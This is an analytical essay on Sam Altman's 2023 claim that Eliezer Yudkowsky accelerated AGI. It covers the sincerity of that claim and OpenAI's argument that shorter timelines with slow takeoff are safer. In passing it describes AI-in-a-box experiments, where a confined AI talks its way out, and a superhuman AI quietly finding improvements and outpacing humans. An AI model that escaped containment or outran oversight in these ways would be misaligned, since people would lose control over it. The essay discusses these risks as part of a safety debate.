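# Sam Altman's 2023 claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone to accelerate AGI

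## What Altman said, and to whom

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote on Twitter (now X) that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can do. Yudkowsky, who wanted AGI stopped, is the most prominent of the risk writers, the people who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

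Altman gave three reasons. Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI. He had helped DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, raise money when the subject was "extremely outside the overton window", or too strange for most respectable people to discuss. He had also been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman ended the list with "etc.", so he evidently had more reasons in mind. In a follow-up post he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

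The wording of the main post is well documented. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), an issue of an AI newsletter, reproduced the post with its date later the same month, and other outlets quoted matching phrases, including "critical in the decision" in The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. The Nobel post is less well documented. Bloomberg quoted a fragment, "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize", in a newsletter. NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises press coverage, repeated the fragment while attacking Bloomberg for taking the dangers of AI too lightly, and had no obvious reason to alter Altman's words. But the "might someday" before the fragment is Bloomberg's paraphrase, so it is a poor guide to how firmly Altman put the point.

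Altman made some of his claims more strongly than others. He marked the superlative as his own judgement with "IMO" (in my opinion), then opened the list of reasons with "certainly". He claimed very little about DeepMind by saying Yudkowsky "helped", since a person can help with a fundraising effort that would have succeeded anyway. Calling Yudkowsky "critical" to OpenAI was a much stronger claim. He didn't name anyone in "many of us", but the phrase must include Altman himself and presumably other people who went on to found or work at AI companies. He referred to Yudkowsky by first name and in the third person, so he was addressing other readers, though Yudkowsky could read the post too.

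### Altman and Yudkowsky

Altman dropped out of Stanford and at 19 co-founded Loopt, an app for sharing one's location with friends. In 2014 he became president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others, as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. He said at the time that concern about the dangers of AGI was part of the reason. He became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. The board removed him in November 2023, nine months after the remark, and reinstated him five days later.

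OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman presented it as an "early demo" with many limitations, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison, reprinting it three years later, called low key. By OpenAI's count, more than a million people signed up within five days. When Altman wrote about Yudkowsky nine weeks after the release, he was the head of a company that had just made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

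Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "singularity" is the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, and at the time Yudkowsky wanted to get there quickly. According to a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the institute's original aim was to speed up the singularity because Yudkowsky believed around 2001 that "gray goo" would otherwise kill everyone. Gray goo is a hypothetical disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. On that view, humanity's best protection was a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and delaying it was dangerous.

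That comment is a compressed, second-hand summary, but Yudkowsky's later work clearly shows the change of mind that followed. In the early 2000s he came to think that a superintelligence would not be benevolent by default. Before that, in 2000, he would have taken Altman's remark as a compliment. By 2004 he was proposing a scheme he called coherent extrapolated volition, for building an AI that would pursue what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend is now called alignment, and TIME (2023) counts Yudkowsky among the founders of the field.

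He spread these ideas mostly by writing. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, and published hundreds of articles there on the dangers of AI. His arguments influenced *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Spectator describes him as a key thinker behind effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money and career. By 2022 he had given up on a technical solution arriving in time. On 1 April that year he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity", and TIME reports that he put the chance of human survival at zero. Although it was April Fools' Day, TIME took the announcement seriously. A spokesperson told the magazine that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement contributions, because it expects AI to change the future so much that ordinary retirement planning is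 pointless.

### From December 2022 to March 2023

Altman and Yudkowsky were not friends when the remark appeared, and may never have met in person. On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky wrote to Altman on Twitter, "So far as I can remember, we've never met," and wondered what "other heroes" Altman must have in mind. He seems to have been replying to something Altman had said about his heroes, and to have thought that Altman counted him among them. On 26 December Altman told his followers that there would be "scary moments" and serious disruption on the way to AGI, but that the benefits could be so great that the difficulties were worth overcoming.

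Altman made the remark on 3 February. Later that month Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, and told its hosts that he expected AI to kill everyone. He said the technology then on show could not end the world by itself, but some of the "vast quantities of money" going into the field would probably accomplish something. Altman had just credited him with steering money towards DeepMind. Yudkowsky told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", found that people listened, and decided to do more of the same.

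A few days after the interview, on a Thursday night, Altman posted a badly lit selfie of himself, Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. Smoking Robot took the picture as Altman's answer to the podcast but wondered whether it was real, since the two men had apparently never met. TIME later treated it as genuine. NewsBusters dates Yudkowsky's podcast comments to 23 February, which was the last Thursday of the month. If Smoking Robot has the order and the weekday right, the 23rd is more likely the date of the selfie, and the interview came out earlier that week. The difference of a few days doesn't affect the dispute. Altman's remark came before the interview that made Yudkowsky widely known outside his own circle, so it cannot have been a response to that interview.

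Bloomberg covered the quarrel in March, in a newsletter titled *The OpenAI CEO Disagrees With the Forecast That AI Will Kill Us All*. Its writer presented Yudkowsky as representing a small Silicon Valley faction that expects AI to be a killer, and Altman as representing a rival group that expects abundance. The newsletter is the source of the most common hostile interpretation of the remark, that Altman was "trolling" Yudkowsky. Later that month, Yudkowsky published an article in TIME calling for a total halt to the development of the most powerful systems, under international agreements that would let governments destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

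### What "accelerate AGI" means

Fortune (2025) notes that definitions of "AGI" differ and that the term usually covers AI with "human- or superhuman-level capabilities". The difference between those two levels matters in this dispute. Altman credited Yudkowsky with hastening AGI, meaning a system about as capable as a person across the board, while Yudkowsky mainly fears superintelligence. He and many people at the AI companies expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, but they disagree about how long that would take and whether anyone could control it.

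AGI did not exist in February 2023, and in January 2025 Altman told his followers that OpenAI still had not built it. Accelerating AGI means making it arrive earlier than it otherwise would have, so Altman's 2023 claim that Yudkowsky had done this was about a date still in the future.

That definition depends on a comparison with a world nobody can observe. The difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or act is usually called counterfactual contribution. Suppose AGI arrives in year T, and would have arrived in year T* if Yudkowsky had never written anything. He then accelerated AGI by T* − T years, where a negative number means he slowed it down.

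Counterfactual contribution can be much smaller than visible involvement. If you drive a friend to the station when a bus would have got them there in time, you have helped, but they would have caught the train anyway. Yudkowsky's contribution to accelerating AGI should also be counted net of anything he did to slow it. He may have drawn some people into building AGI and persuaded others to stay away from it or to work on safety instead, but Altman lists only ways he sped it up.

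### Four questions

Commentators differed on whether Altman meant what he wrote. The Bloomberg writer thought he might be needling Yudkowsky, while Smoking Robot took the February post as sincere, if unwelcome, credit and saw the hostility in the selfie. Altman's sincerity matters much more for judging him than for judging Yudkowsky's influence, because people often tease one another with things that are true, and sincere people misremember.

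The three reasons are historical claims that can be checked against dates, investors and founders. Altman knows only some of this firsthand. He was there when OpenAI began, and he can report what first interested him in AGI. He had no part in founding DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 while he was still running Loopt. He may have heard the story from Peter Thiel, an early DeepMind investor who became the main backer of Altman's investment fund in 2012. His account of DeepMind would then be secondhand, though from someone well placed to know.

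Even if all three reasons are true, it does not follow that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. The claim ranks him above the researchers who invented the methods behind modern AI, the investors who paid for the computers, and Altman himself, whose company's chatbot had reached a million people in under a week. Altman did not compare him with any of them. If his reasons hold, Yudkowsky mattered to the start of two important laboratories and to the careers of some of the people in them, but it is harder to estimate how much sooner AGI will come as a result.

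Whether Altman's claim is praise or blame depends on whether the world is better off getting AGI sooner. A peace prize implies that it is, and Altman has argued that an early start could make the arrival of AGI safer. Yudkowsky expects that arrival to end in extinction, so the claim, if true, would be close to the worst thing anyone could say about him. Altman's emphasis has shifted since 2023. Ma (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* that in September 2026 he proposed Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for the prize if the United States and China could reach a deal on AI development, even one limited to shared standards and testing. That same month he publicly agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, that advanced AI development should slow down.

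## Was Altman sincere or mocking?

There are four plausible ways to read Altman's post. He may have sincerely meant that Yudkowsky hastened AGI and that the world should thank him for it. He may have been sarcastic and believed none of it. He may have been taunting Yudkowsky with claims that Altman himself believed. Or he may have been shifting responsibility to a critic, so that anyone who blamed OpenAI for racing ahead would have to blame Yudkowsky too.

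The sincere and mocking readings overlap, because someone praising Yudkowsky and someone taunting him can hold the same factual beliefs and differ only in how they want him to feel. But the two readings lead to different expectations about what else Altman would say and do.

| If Altman was... | he believed... | and you would expect... |
|---|---|---|
| praising sincerely | his three reasons, and that hastening AGI was good | similar views elsewhere, decent relations with Yudkowsky's circle, and no reluctance to say he meant it |
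| purely sarcastic | none of it | scorn for the idea that AI could kill everyone, and silly or invented reasons |
| taunting with the truth | his three reasons, and that they would hurt | accurate details, a choice of whatever stung most, and other jokes with a serious point |
| passing responsibility | enough of it to be useful | the same argument again whenever critics blamed OpenAI, and little said about his own part |

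### The sting

Nobody who knew Yudkowsky's work could have expected him to enjoy the post, which told a large audience that he had hurt his own cause. An admirer who cared about his feelings could have thanked him privately, or thanked him for his warnings instead. Altman's suggestion of a peace prize also sounds mocking, since Yudkowsky thought he had failed to save anybody.

The best-known version of the hostile reading comes from Ellen Huet (2023), in Bloomberg's *The OpenAI CEO Disagrees With the Forecast That AI Will Kill Us All*. She wrote that the post "certainly seemed like rubbing salt in a wound", but she called it trolling only if read "a certain way". The joke, she explained, was that Yudkowsky had tried to prevent the thing he feared most and had "significantly hastened its arrival". That taunt works only if Yudkowsky did hasten AGI, or might have. Huet never suggested that Altman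 disbelieved his own words. She herself reported that Yudkowsky had helped convince Elon Musk to take the danger seriously, and that Musk went on to co-found OpenAI with the aim of creating safer AI.

Yudkowsky told Huet that he could not know whether Altman was trolling him. Altman declined to comment, and he doesn't seem to have explained the remark publicly since. His silence fits a taunt slightly better than sincere praise or an attempt to spread the blame for OpenAI. If he had meant the praise, he could easily have said so and looked gracious, and if he had wanted to spread the blame, a Bloomberg reporter was offering him a bigger audience. Still, chief executives decline to comment for many mundane reasons. Yudkowsky's answer is more interesting, because he didn't call the post malicious even though doing so would have gained him sympathy.

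The timing is weaker evidence of malice than Huet made it look. She set the post beside Yudkowsky's account of crying alone at night after OpenAI's creation and thinking, "We will not have more grace, not even here at the very end." He told that story on a podcast in February, presumably Bankless, and the Bankless interview came out after Altman's post. Altman knew that Yudkowsky opposed what OpenAI was doing, but he may well not have known how personal the grief was. People who first saw the post in the newsletter in March did know, which makes Altman look crueller than he may have been.

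The selfie is also inconclusive. Smoking Robot saw hostility in it, while Huet took it as a sign that the quarrel was milder than it seemed, since the two men could "still hang out together at parties". If the picture is genuine, Yudkowsky was willing to pose with Altman about three weeks after the remark, which suggests that he hadn't taken it as an unforgivable insult. Their December 2022 exchange about heroes is just as ambiguous, since Altman may have been sincerely calling Yudkowsky a hero or joking at his expense.

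### How Altman jokes about AI

Altman does joke about AGI with a straight face. Later in 2023 he wrote on a Reddit forum that "AGI has been achieved internally", which readers could easily take as an announcement by the head of OpenAI. DailyAI reported that he soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment. He never added a similar note to his post about Yudkowsky. The comparison is imperfect, because people might have acted on a false report that AGI existed, and a joke about Yudkowsky's place in history carried no such risk. But it shows that Altman will admit he was joking when he thinks people have taken him too literally.

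A joke Altman made in June 2015 is closer in spirit. He told an audience at a conference run by Airbnb that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". According to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), he said in the same interview that he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were Barack Obama, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. So he joked about the end of the world while apparently putting some of his own money into preventing it.

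An amused tone is not a reliable sign that Altman didn't believe what he was saying. His 2015 quip was flippant but fairly summarized what he had been writing on his blog that year. His claim about Yudkowsky may likewise have been a deliberately outrageous way of putting something he thought was roughly right.

### What he had written before

Altman's 2015 blog posts are the strongest evidence that his claim wasn't pure sarcasm. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was less likely to be evil than to care little about people and wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal, since most goals could use resources that humans are using now. Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument for years. Altman also wrote that one of his favourite explanations for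 why we see no sign of aliens was that perhaps every intelligent species builds machines that destroy it.

In the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested, for example, that past a certain point developers should have to work on computers cut off from any network. He doubted that this would stop anything except accidents, because "humans will always be the weak link", and pointed readers to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments". Yudkowsky had made these famous by playing a confined AI in a text chat and trying to talk another person into letting him out. The people Altman thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

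Eight years before the remark, Altman shared Yudkowsky's main worry, knew his best-known experiment, and was sending drafts to the head of Yudkowsky's institute. OpenAI did not yet exist, so he had no AI company to promote. With that history, Altman could still have been mocking Yudkowsky, but he could hardly have thought it absurd that Yudkowsky had influenced people like him.

The same posts also give some reason to doubt Altman's sincerity, because neither names Yudkowsky. Altman called Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject, and he drew on lessons from his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab. If Yudkowsky had got him interested in AGI, the posts were a natural place to say so. Altman may have left him out because he was trying to persuade people who found the whole topic strange, and Bostrom was an Oxford professor with a well-received book while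 Yudkowsky was a self-taught blogger. Altman may also have picked up Yudkowsky's ideas through Bostrom without keeping track of who had them first. Still, his praise in 2023 was much warmer than anything he published in 2015.

A line from the second post helps explain how Altman could have meant the praise. He wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" because he thought a great deal would depend on the first superhuman system. Someone with that view doesn't regard acceleration as bad in itself, and can thank a person for it if the right people got the head start.

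### The weeks around the remark

Altman was still talking about catastrophe when he wrote about Yudkowsky. Eight days before the remark, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...* (Bove, 2023) reported his view that if things went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI at the end of May. One could object that such warnings also advertise how powerful a company's products are. That objection has some force against his 2023 statements but much less against his 2015 posts.

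On 24 February, three weeks after the remark, OpenAI published a policy statement suggesting that it might be safer for AGI to arrive sooner, which is the view you would need to hold to think that hastening AGI deserved a peace prize. Altman had also shown a draft to Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. Soares (2023) published his comments on the draft in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. Altman was therefore probably thinking about the argument when he wrote his posts about Yudkowsky, or had been very recently, so the line about the Nobel Prize looks less like a joke than it does on its own.

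If Altman believed that reaching AGI sooner was safer, he could have thanked Yudkowsky sincerely and also enjoyed telling him that his life's work had the opposite effect to the one he wanted, so the belief doesn't prove he was being kind. Asking Soares for comments shows that Altman thought people at MIRI had opinions worth reading, which makes it harder to believe he regarded the whole group as a joke. But it doesn't show much warmth, since a company can easily consult its critics and then ignore them.

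Altman's later use of the Nobel Peace Prize points the same way, though only weakly. When he proposed Trump and Xi for it in September 2026, he called the prospect "wonderful" and described how each country might check on the other. He was clearly not being sarcastic, but he was also holding out the prize to a president who, as Ma notes, has been very vocal about deserving it. The deal he had in mind would also restrain AI developers, which is a conventional reason for a peace prize, whereas in 2023 he had proposed the prize for someone he thought had sped them up.

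### Altman as a witness

Altman had reasons to write the post whether or not it was true. OpenAI was hiring researchers, many of whom worried about the dangers of AI, and it helped the company to look like a product of that worry rather than a betrayal of it. The post also weakened Yudkowsky, Altman's best-known critic, because it is hard to attack a company for existing when its chief executive says you were essential to its creation.

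However, some details run against Altman's interests. DeepMind was OpenAI's most important rival, and he gained nothing obvious by crediting Yudkowsky with helping it. He also gave Yudkowsky some of the credit for OpenAI, which he could have kept for himself and his co-founders. If he had invented the history to suit himself, he would probably have left DeepMind out.

Altman may have wanted to shift blame when he posted, but he probably had no sustained strategy for doing so. He seems to have made the argument in one pair of posts and then dropped it. Critics went on blaming OpenAI for setting off a race, and he could have kept replying that Yudkowsky, the leading writer on AI risk, had helped start it.

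Altman's general reliability is a separate matter. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses Farrow and Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker, which reported that former colleagues accused Altman of a pattern of deception. Altman attributed the criticism to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. Distrust of him is also common among Yudkowsky's readers. On LessWrong, Nikola Jurkovic puzzled over a passage in a Nate Silver book where Altman apparently told Silver that OpenAI was not pursuing AI that improves itself. Jurkovic guessed that the two had misunderstood each other. A commenter replied that he wouldn't trust an Altman quote in a book, or what Altman says in general.

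Former colleagues mostly accused Altman of telling people what they wanted to hear. Their complaints are a reason to check what he says about OpenAI against other people's memories and documents, but they are less useful for judging his tone here, because Yudkowsky plainly did not want to hear that he had accelerated AGI. Altman may have been playing to his other followers, many of whom were excited about AGI and would have enjoyed the irony. He wrote the words himself, so they can't be the result of a misunderstanding with an interviewer.

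Altman most likely believed his three reasons, at least roughly, and knew they would sting. Pure sarcasm doesn't fit his record well. He is about as likely to have meant mainly to thank Yudkowsky as mainly to needle him, and he may not have been sure himself.

### How the doubt disappeared

By 2025, journalists were quoting the post as if it were sincere. That September, Kevin Roose of The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. In the version syndicated in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, Roose called Yudkowsky's influence on the industry undeniable, citing Altman's description of him as "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and Altman's suggestion that he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

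Roose didn't mention that the remark might be a joke, and he also left out Altman's main claim, that Yudkowsky had accelerated AGI. Roose's sentence about the prize comes straight after one about Yudkowsky being among the first to warn of the risks, so readers would naturally assume that Altman wanted to honour him for the warnings. Altman's point was closer to the reverse, but without the claim about acceleration, readers couldn't see the sting in his remark.

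James Ball did something similar a month later, when he reviewed the book for The Spectator. He wrote that Altman "credited" Yudkowsky with being critical to OpenAI's creation, and didn't mention trolling. Ball found the book poorly argued and partly dangerous, but he used Altman's words to explain why his readers should pay attention to a man they might otherwise ignore. Huet had presented the post as a jab at Yudkowsky, but by 2025 writers were citing it as a sign of his importance.

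Roose and Ball had other grounds for thinking Yudkowsky influential. Roose reported that he routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Their accounts give some support to Altman's claim that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI, and they have no quarrel with Yudkowsky. But for his role in OpenAI's founding, both Roose and Ball relied on Altman's word "critical", a strong word that a person might use to exaggerate for effect. They should have told readers that the only reporter known to have asked Altman about his tone got no answer.

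### Tone and truth

Altman's tone matters to the history only because it affects how strong his post is as evidence. That strength depends on how much more likely he was to call Yudkowsky "critical" to OpenAI if that was true than if it was false.

If Altman was sincere, the gap is large, although he was recalling events from more than seven years earlier and may have misjudged how much one person's writing had mattered. If he was purely sarcastic, there is no gap, and the post is not evidence of how OpenAI began. If he was passing responsibility, he had a motive to choose too strong a word here. A taunt falls somewhere in between, and it is better evidence than it might seem, because Yudkowsky knew a good deal about what he had and hadn't done and would have shrugged off a charge he knew was invented. To hurt him, Altman had to stay near the truth, though he could exaggerate how Yudkowsky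 ranked against everyone else.

What Yudkowsky did doesn't depend on whether Altman was sincere. If Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first big investor, he did so in 2010, whatever Altman felt about him in February 2023. Whether Altman was teasing or serious also doesn't show whether Yudkowsky played a part in starting OpenAI.

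## The Nobel Prize comment and the argument that sooner is safer

Whether or not Altman was teasing, he had an argument that someone who hastened AGI would deserve a peace prize. He thought AGI would be safer if it came sooner, whereas most people who fear a technology want it to arrive later so that researchers have longer to prepare. He expected that an AGI built soon would probably improve gradually, while one built much later might improve all at once, which he feared more.

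Altman explained this in OpenAI's policy statement of 24 February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He had already called an early AGI "safer" that January, in an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos. Some readers of the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* were puzzled by the word. One commented that Altman could have said "better", since plenty of people want the benefits of AGI early, and guessed that he was worried about China's government getting ahead, but Altman gave different reasons in February.

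### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists, so people with "short" timelines expect it soon. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which takes years in a slow takeoff and days or weeks in a fast one. AGI could arrive soon and take a decade to become a superintelligence, or arrive in 2060 and become one in a weekend. Short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff form a grid with four boxes.

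| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | little time before AGI, then years in which to study it | little time before AGI and almost none afterwards |
| Long timelines | the most time of all, both before and after AGI | long preparation, then a sudden jump |

Altman wrote that "many of us" thought the top left box, short timelines with a slow takeoff, was the "safest quadrant". The box below it has the same slow takeoff and more years to prepare, so his claim makes sense only if timelines affect the odds of a slow takeoff, as he thought they did.

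As an invented example, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a slow takeoff and a 30% chance of surviving a fast one. If an early AGI has an 80% chance of taking off slowly, the overall chance of survival is 78%. If a late AGI has only a 40% chance of taking off slowly, the overall chance falls to 54%. Waiting would then be the better choice only if the extra years of preparation raised the chance of survival by more than 24 percentage points. Altman gave no numbers, but his argument depends on something like this pattern being true.

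### Unused computing power

Altman expected the pattern mainly because of the "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that AI developers could use but haven't yet. Chips get cheaper even when nobody is working on AGI, because phones, games and ordinary data centres need them too. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much after a ten-year delay. The first lab to work out how to build AGI could then immediately run a huge number of copies or train a far larger successor. Labs that have been using every chip they can afford have no such reserve and must wait for manufacturers to make more.

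Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* extended the point from chips to ideas, though he admitted he was guessing at OpenAI's reasoning. In his account, if researchers work hard now, they will find the easy improvements in method while AI is still weak, and progress will then depend on hardware, which is expensive and hard to buy in secret. If they hold back, an AI somewhat smarter than any human could find them itself and get far ahead before anyone noticed.

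This argument assumes that the supply of chips grows on its own, but Altman has worked hard to make it grow faster. In early 2024 he was trying to raise money for chip manufacturing, as much as $7 trillion by some press accounts. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that, by Altman's own reasoning of a year earlier, more chips would make the transition to AGI more dangerous. Soon afterwards, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman predicted that computing power would be "the currency of the future". OpenAI signed deals for more than a trillion dollars' worth of it in 2025 and has since designed its own chip, Jalapeño. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported that Jalapeño did more work per kilowatt than commercial systems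 in a public benchmark.

A large fleet of working chips is also a reserve of computing power for AGI, though OpenAI could answer that an overhang consists of idle chips and that it puts its own to work at once. Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning that it runs finished models rather than training new ones, and chips that now answer ChatGPT users could later run copies of an AGI. The labs of 2023 were also far from using all the computing power that money could buy, as the spending of 2025 shows.

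The overhang argument may still justify starting research early, but it is a poor reason to buy more chips. If overhang is the main danger, the obvious remedy is to slow the growth of hardware. Altman came close to saying so in the February statement, where he suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

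### Coordination among developers

Altman also wrote that shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination". He didn't explain why, but the usual reason is that only a handful of companies could build AGI if it came soon, and the leaders of most of them already took the danger seriously. He noted separately that AGI seems to need so much computing power that the world will know who is working on it. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

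Alexander called the charter clause a great start but asked who would decide that the moment had come, and which rivals counted as careful. He was much harsher about OpenAI's record. He wrote that people working on alignment in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so the plan was to let it go slowly and get everything right. Then Elon Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". In Alexander's view, the team that remained after Musk left did almost everything it could to challenge the rest of the industry to a race.

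A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that "everyone" had never been trying to avoid a race, and certainly not the chipmaker Nvidia, the big technology companies or the universities. The essay now refers to "all the alignment people", a much smaller group. This narrower history is more believable, but it also makes the plan look fragile, because a few worried people could not stop a large company from competing with DeepMind. OpenAI may have started the race earlier than someone else would have.

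Moving fast also attracts competitors, which was a further problem for Altman's coordination argument. Alexander wrote that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and that start-ups soon matched its image generator. He thought nobody gained a lasting lead and everybody moved forward together. He was careless with one example, saying that DeepMind believed it was establishing a lead in 2008, two years before it existed. But events after ChatGPT's release support his argument. By the time Alexander's essay appeared, Musk was approaching researchers about building a rival to ChatGPT.

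There are far more developers now than there were then, but no more leaders. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts hundreds of AI start-ups that have each raised $100 million or more, but describes OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace. Two leaders can negotiate more easily than twenty, but any deal between them would still have to cover the companies close behind, or those companies would catch up.

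Altman no longer presents a small field as an advantage, either. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contrasts a future in which a few hold power with one in which people share it widely, and OpenAI now praises competition for preventing concentrations of power. His earlier and current views are both reasonable, but they partly conflict, because a field open enough to prevent a monopoly is also harder to bring to an agreement.

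### Gradual change

Third, Altman argued that people adapt better to a series of small shocks than to one large one. OpenAI would release successively more powerful systems, and the public, governments and researchers would learn from each. He feared that otherwise there would be only "one shot to get it right".

ChatGPT partly supports Altman's argument. It brought AI to governments' attention years before a secret project would have, while the systems were still too weak to do great harm. But gradual adaptation requires pauses between releases, and Alexander pointed out that OpenAI wasn't pausing. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. If OpenAI really wanted society to adjust, he argued, it would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release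 the next. One of his readers replied that society hasn't fully adapted to sugar, cars or social media after decades, so nobody could ever meet that standard. That is a fair objection to waiting for full adaptation, but it doesn't rule out waiting longer than three months.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that gradual releases would help. In his comments on Altman's draft, he said he expected sharp changes in what AI could do, however OpenAI released its products. He suspected that the plan was "a rationalization for continuing to do the fun/cool work" of making AI more capable. He also didn't think safety researchers needed stronger systems to study. If progress in capabilities stopped immediately, he wrote, they would have many years of catching up to do.

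Altman changed the draft's promise to "avoid" one-shot situations to a promise only to "minimize" them. He also added a sentence saying that safety should progress faster relative to capabilities, which Soares had pressed him on. He thanked nine other outside reviewers by name, so the changes may not all be due to Soares. Soares thought Altman had made room for other opinions without changing his mind about anything important. He praised several passages, including the promise to treat the risks as existential, but still thought OpenAI was on track "to get everyone killed".

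Altman and Yudkowsky disagreed most deeply about whether anyone can choose a slow takeoff. A company can bring AGI forward by spending more, but the speed of what follows may depend mostly on the technology. If one clever discovery can turn a human-level system into a superintelligence, starting early only makes that jump happen sooner. Altman wrote that even a transition that began slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", which suggests the slow part might end when people most needed the time.

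Evidence from 2026 about takeoff speed is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its researchers each ran more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours to troubleshoot researchers' problems because AI agents now handle much of that work. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So far this looks like a slow takeoff, or the approach to one. However, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that AI-driven research could produce rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

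### Losing years now to gain them later

All of Altman's reasons imply trading years before AGI for more time during takeoff. Alexander called giving up those years "burning timeline". He compared OpenAI to an ExxonMobil that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps pumping oil in the meantime. Defenders of OpenAI objected that oil does harm all along, while a harmless chatbot does none. Alexander answered that harmless chatbots still speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, which leaves people less time to make those systems safe.

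The trade may still be worthwhile, and he set out OpenAI's side more fully than Altman had. Researchers in the 1970s could have learned little about AGI by studying industrial robot arms, and a year spent on a nearly dangerous system is worth much more than a year spent on a primitive one. A careful company with a two-year lead should therefore keep moving fast now to preserve that lead, then use it at the end to slow down and study the systems that matter. An early accident might also frighten governments into acting while there was still time. One of his readers argued more simply that if nobody else will stop, at least one of the leading companies should care about safety.

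Suppose that hurrying costs x years before AGI and adds y years to the takeoff, that a takeoff year is worth v ordinary years, and that there is a probability q that companies and governments use the extra time well. Then hurrying pays if

q × v × y > x.

Alexander doubted every term on the left. He didn't think racing had given anyone a lasting lead, which makes y small. The alignment researchers he knew were already fully occupied with existing systems, so v was lower than OpenAI supposed. And q depended on companies giving up profits at the critical moment and on governments responding sensibly to a crisis.

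The size of x matters just as much. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, though Alexander thought forecasters had overreacted. If hurrying brought superintelligence 12 years closer and added two years to the takeoff, each added year would have to be worth more than six ordinary years, even if everyone behaved perfectly. With a 50% chance of good behaviour, each would have to be worth more than 12. But one reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that OpenAI had brought anything forward by more than a year. If so, at the same 50% chance, each extra takeoff year would need to be worth only slightly more than one ordinary year, and Altman's trade looks quite good. People who think OpenAI changed little therefore have less reason to object to its haste, but also less reason to credit anyone with speeding up AGI.

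### OpenAI's proposal for limits

Altman intended to slow down at some point. In the 2023 statement he wrote that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". Three months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers might agree to cap how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

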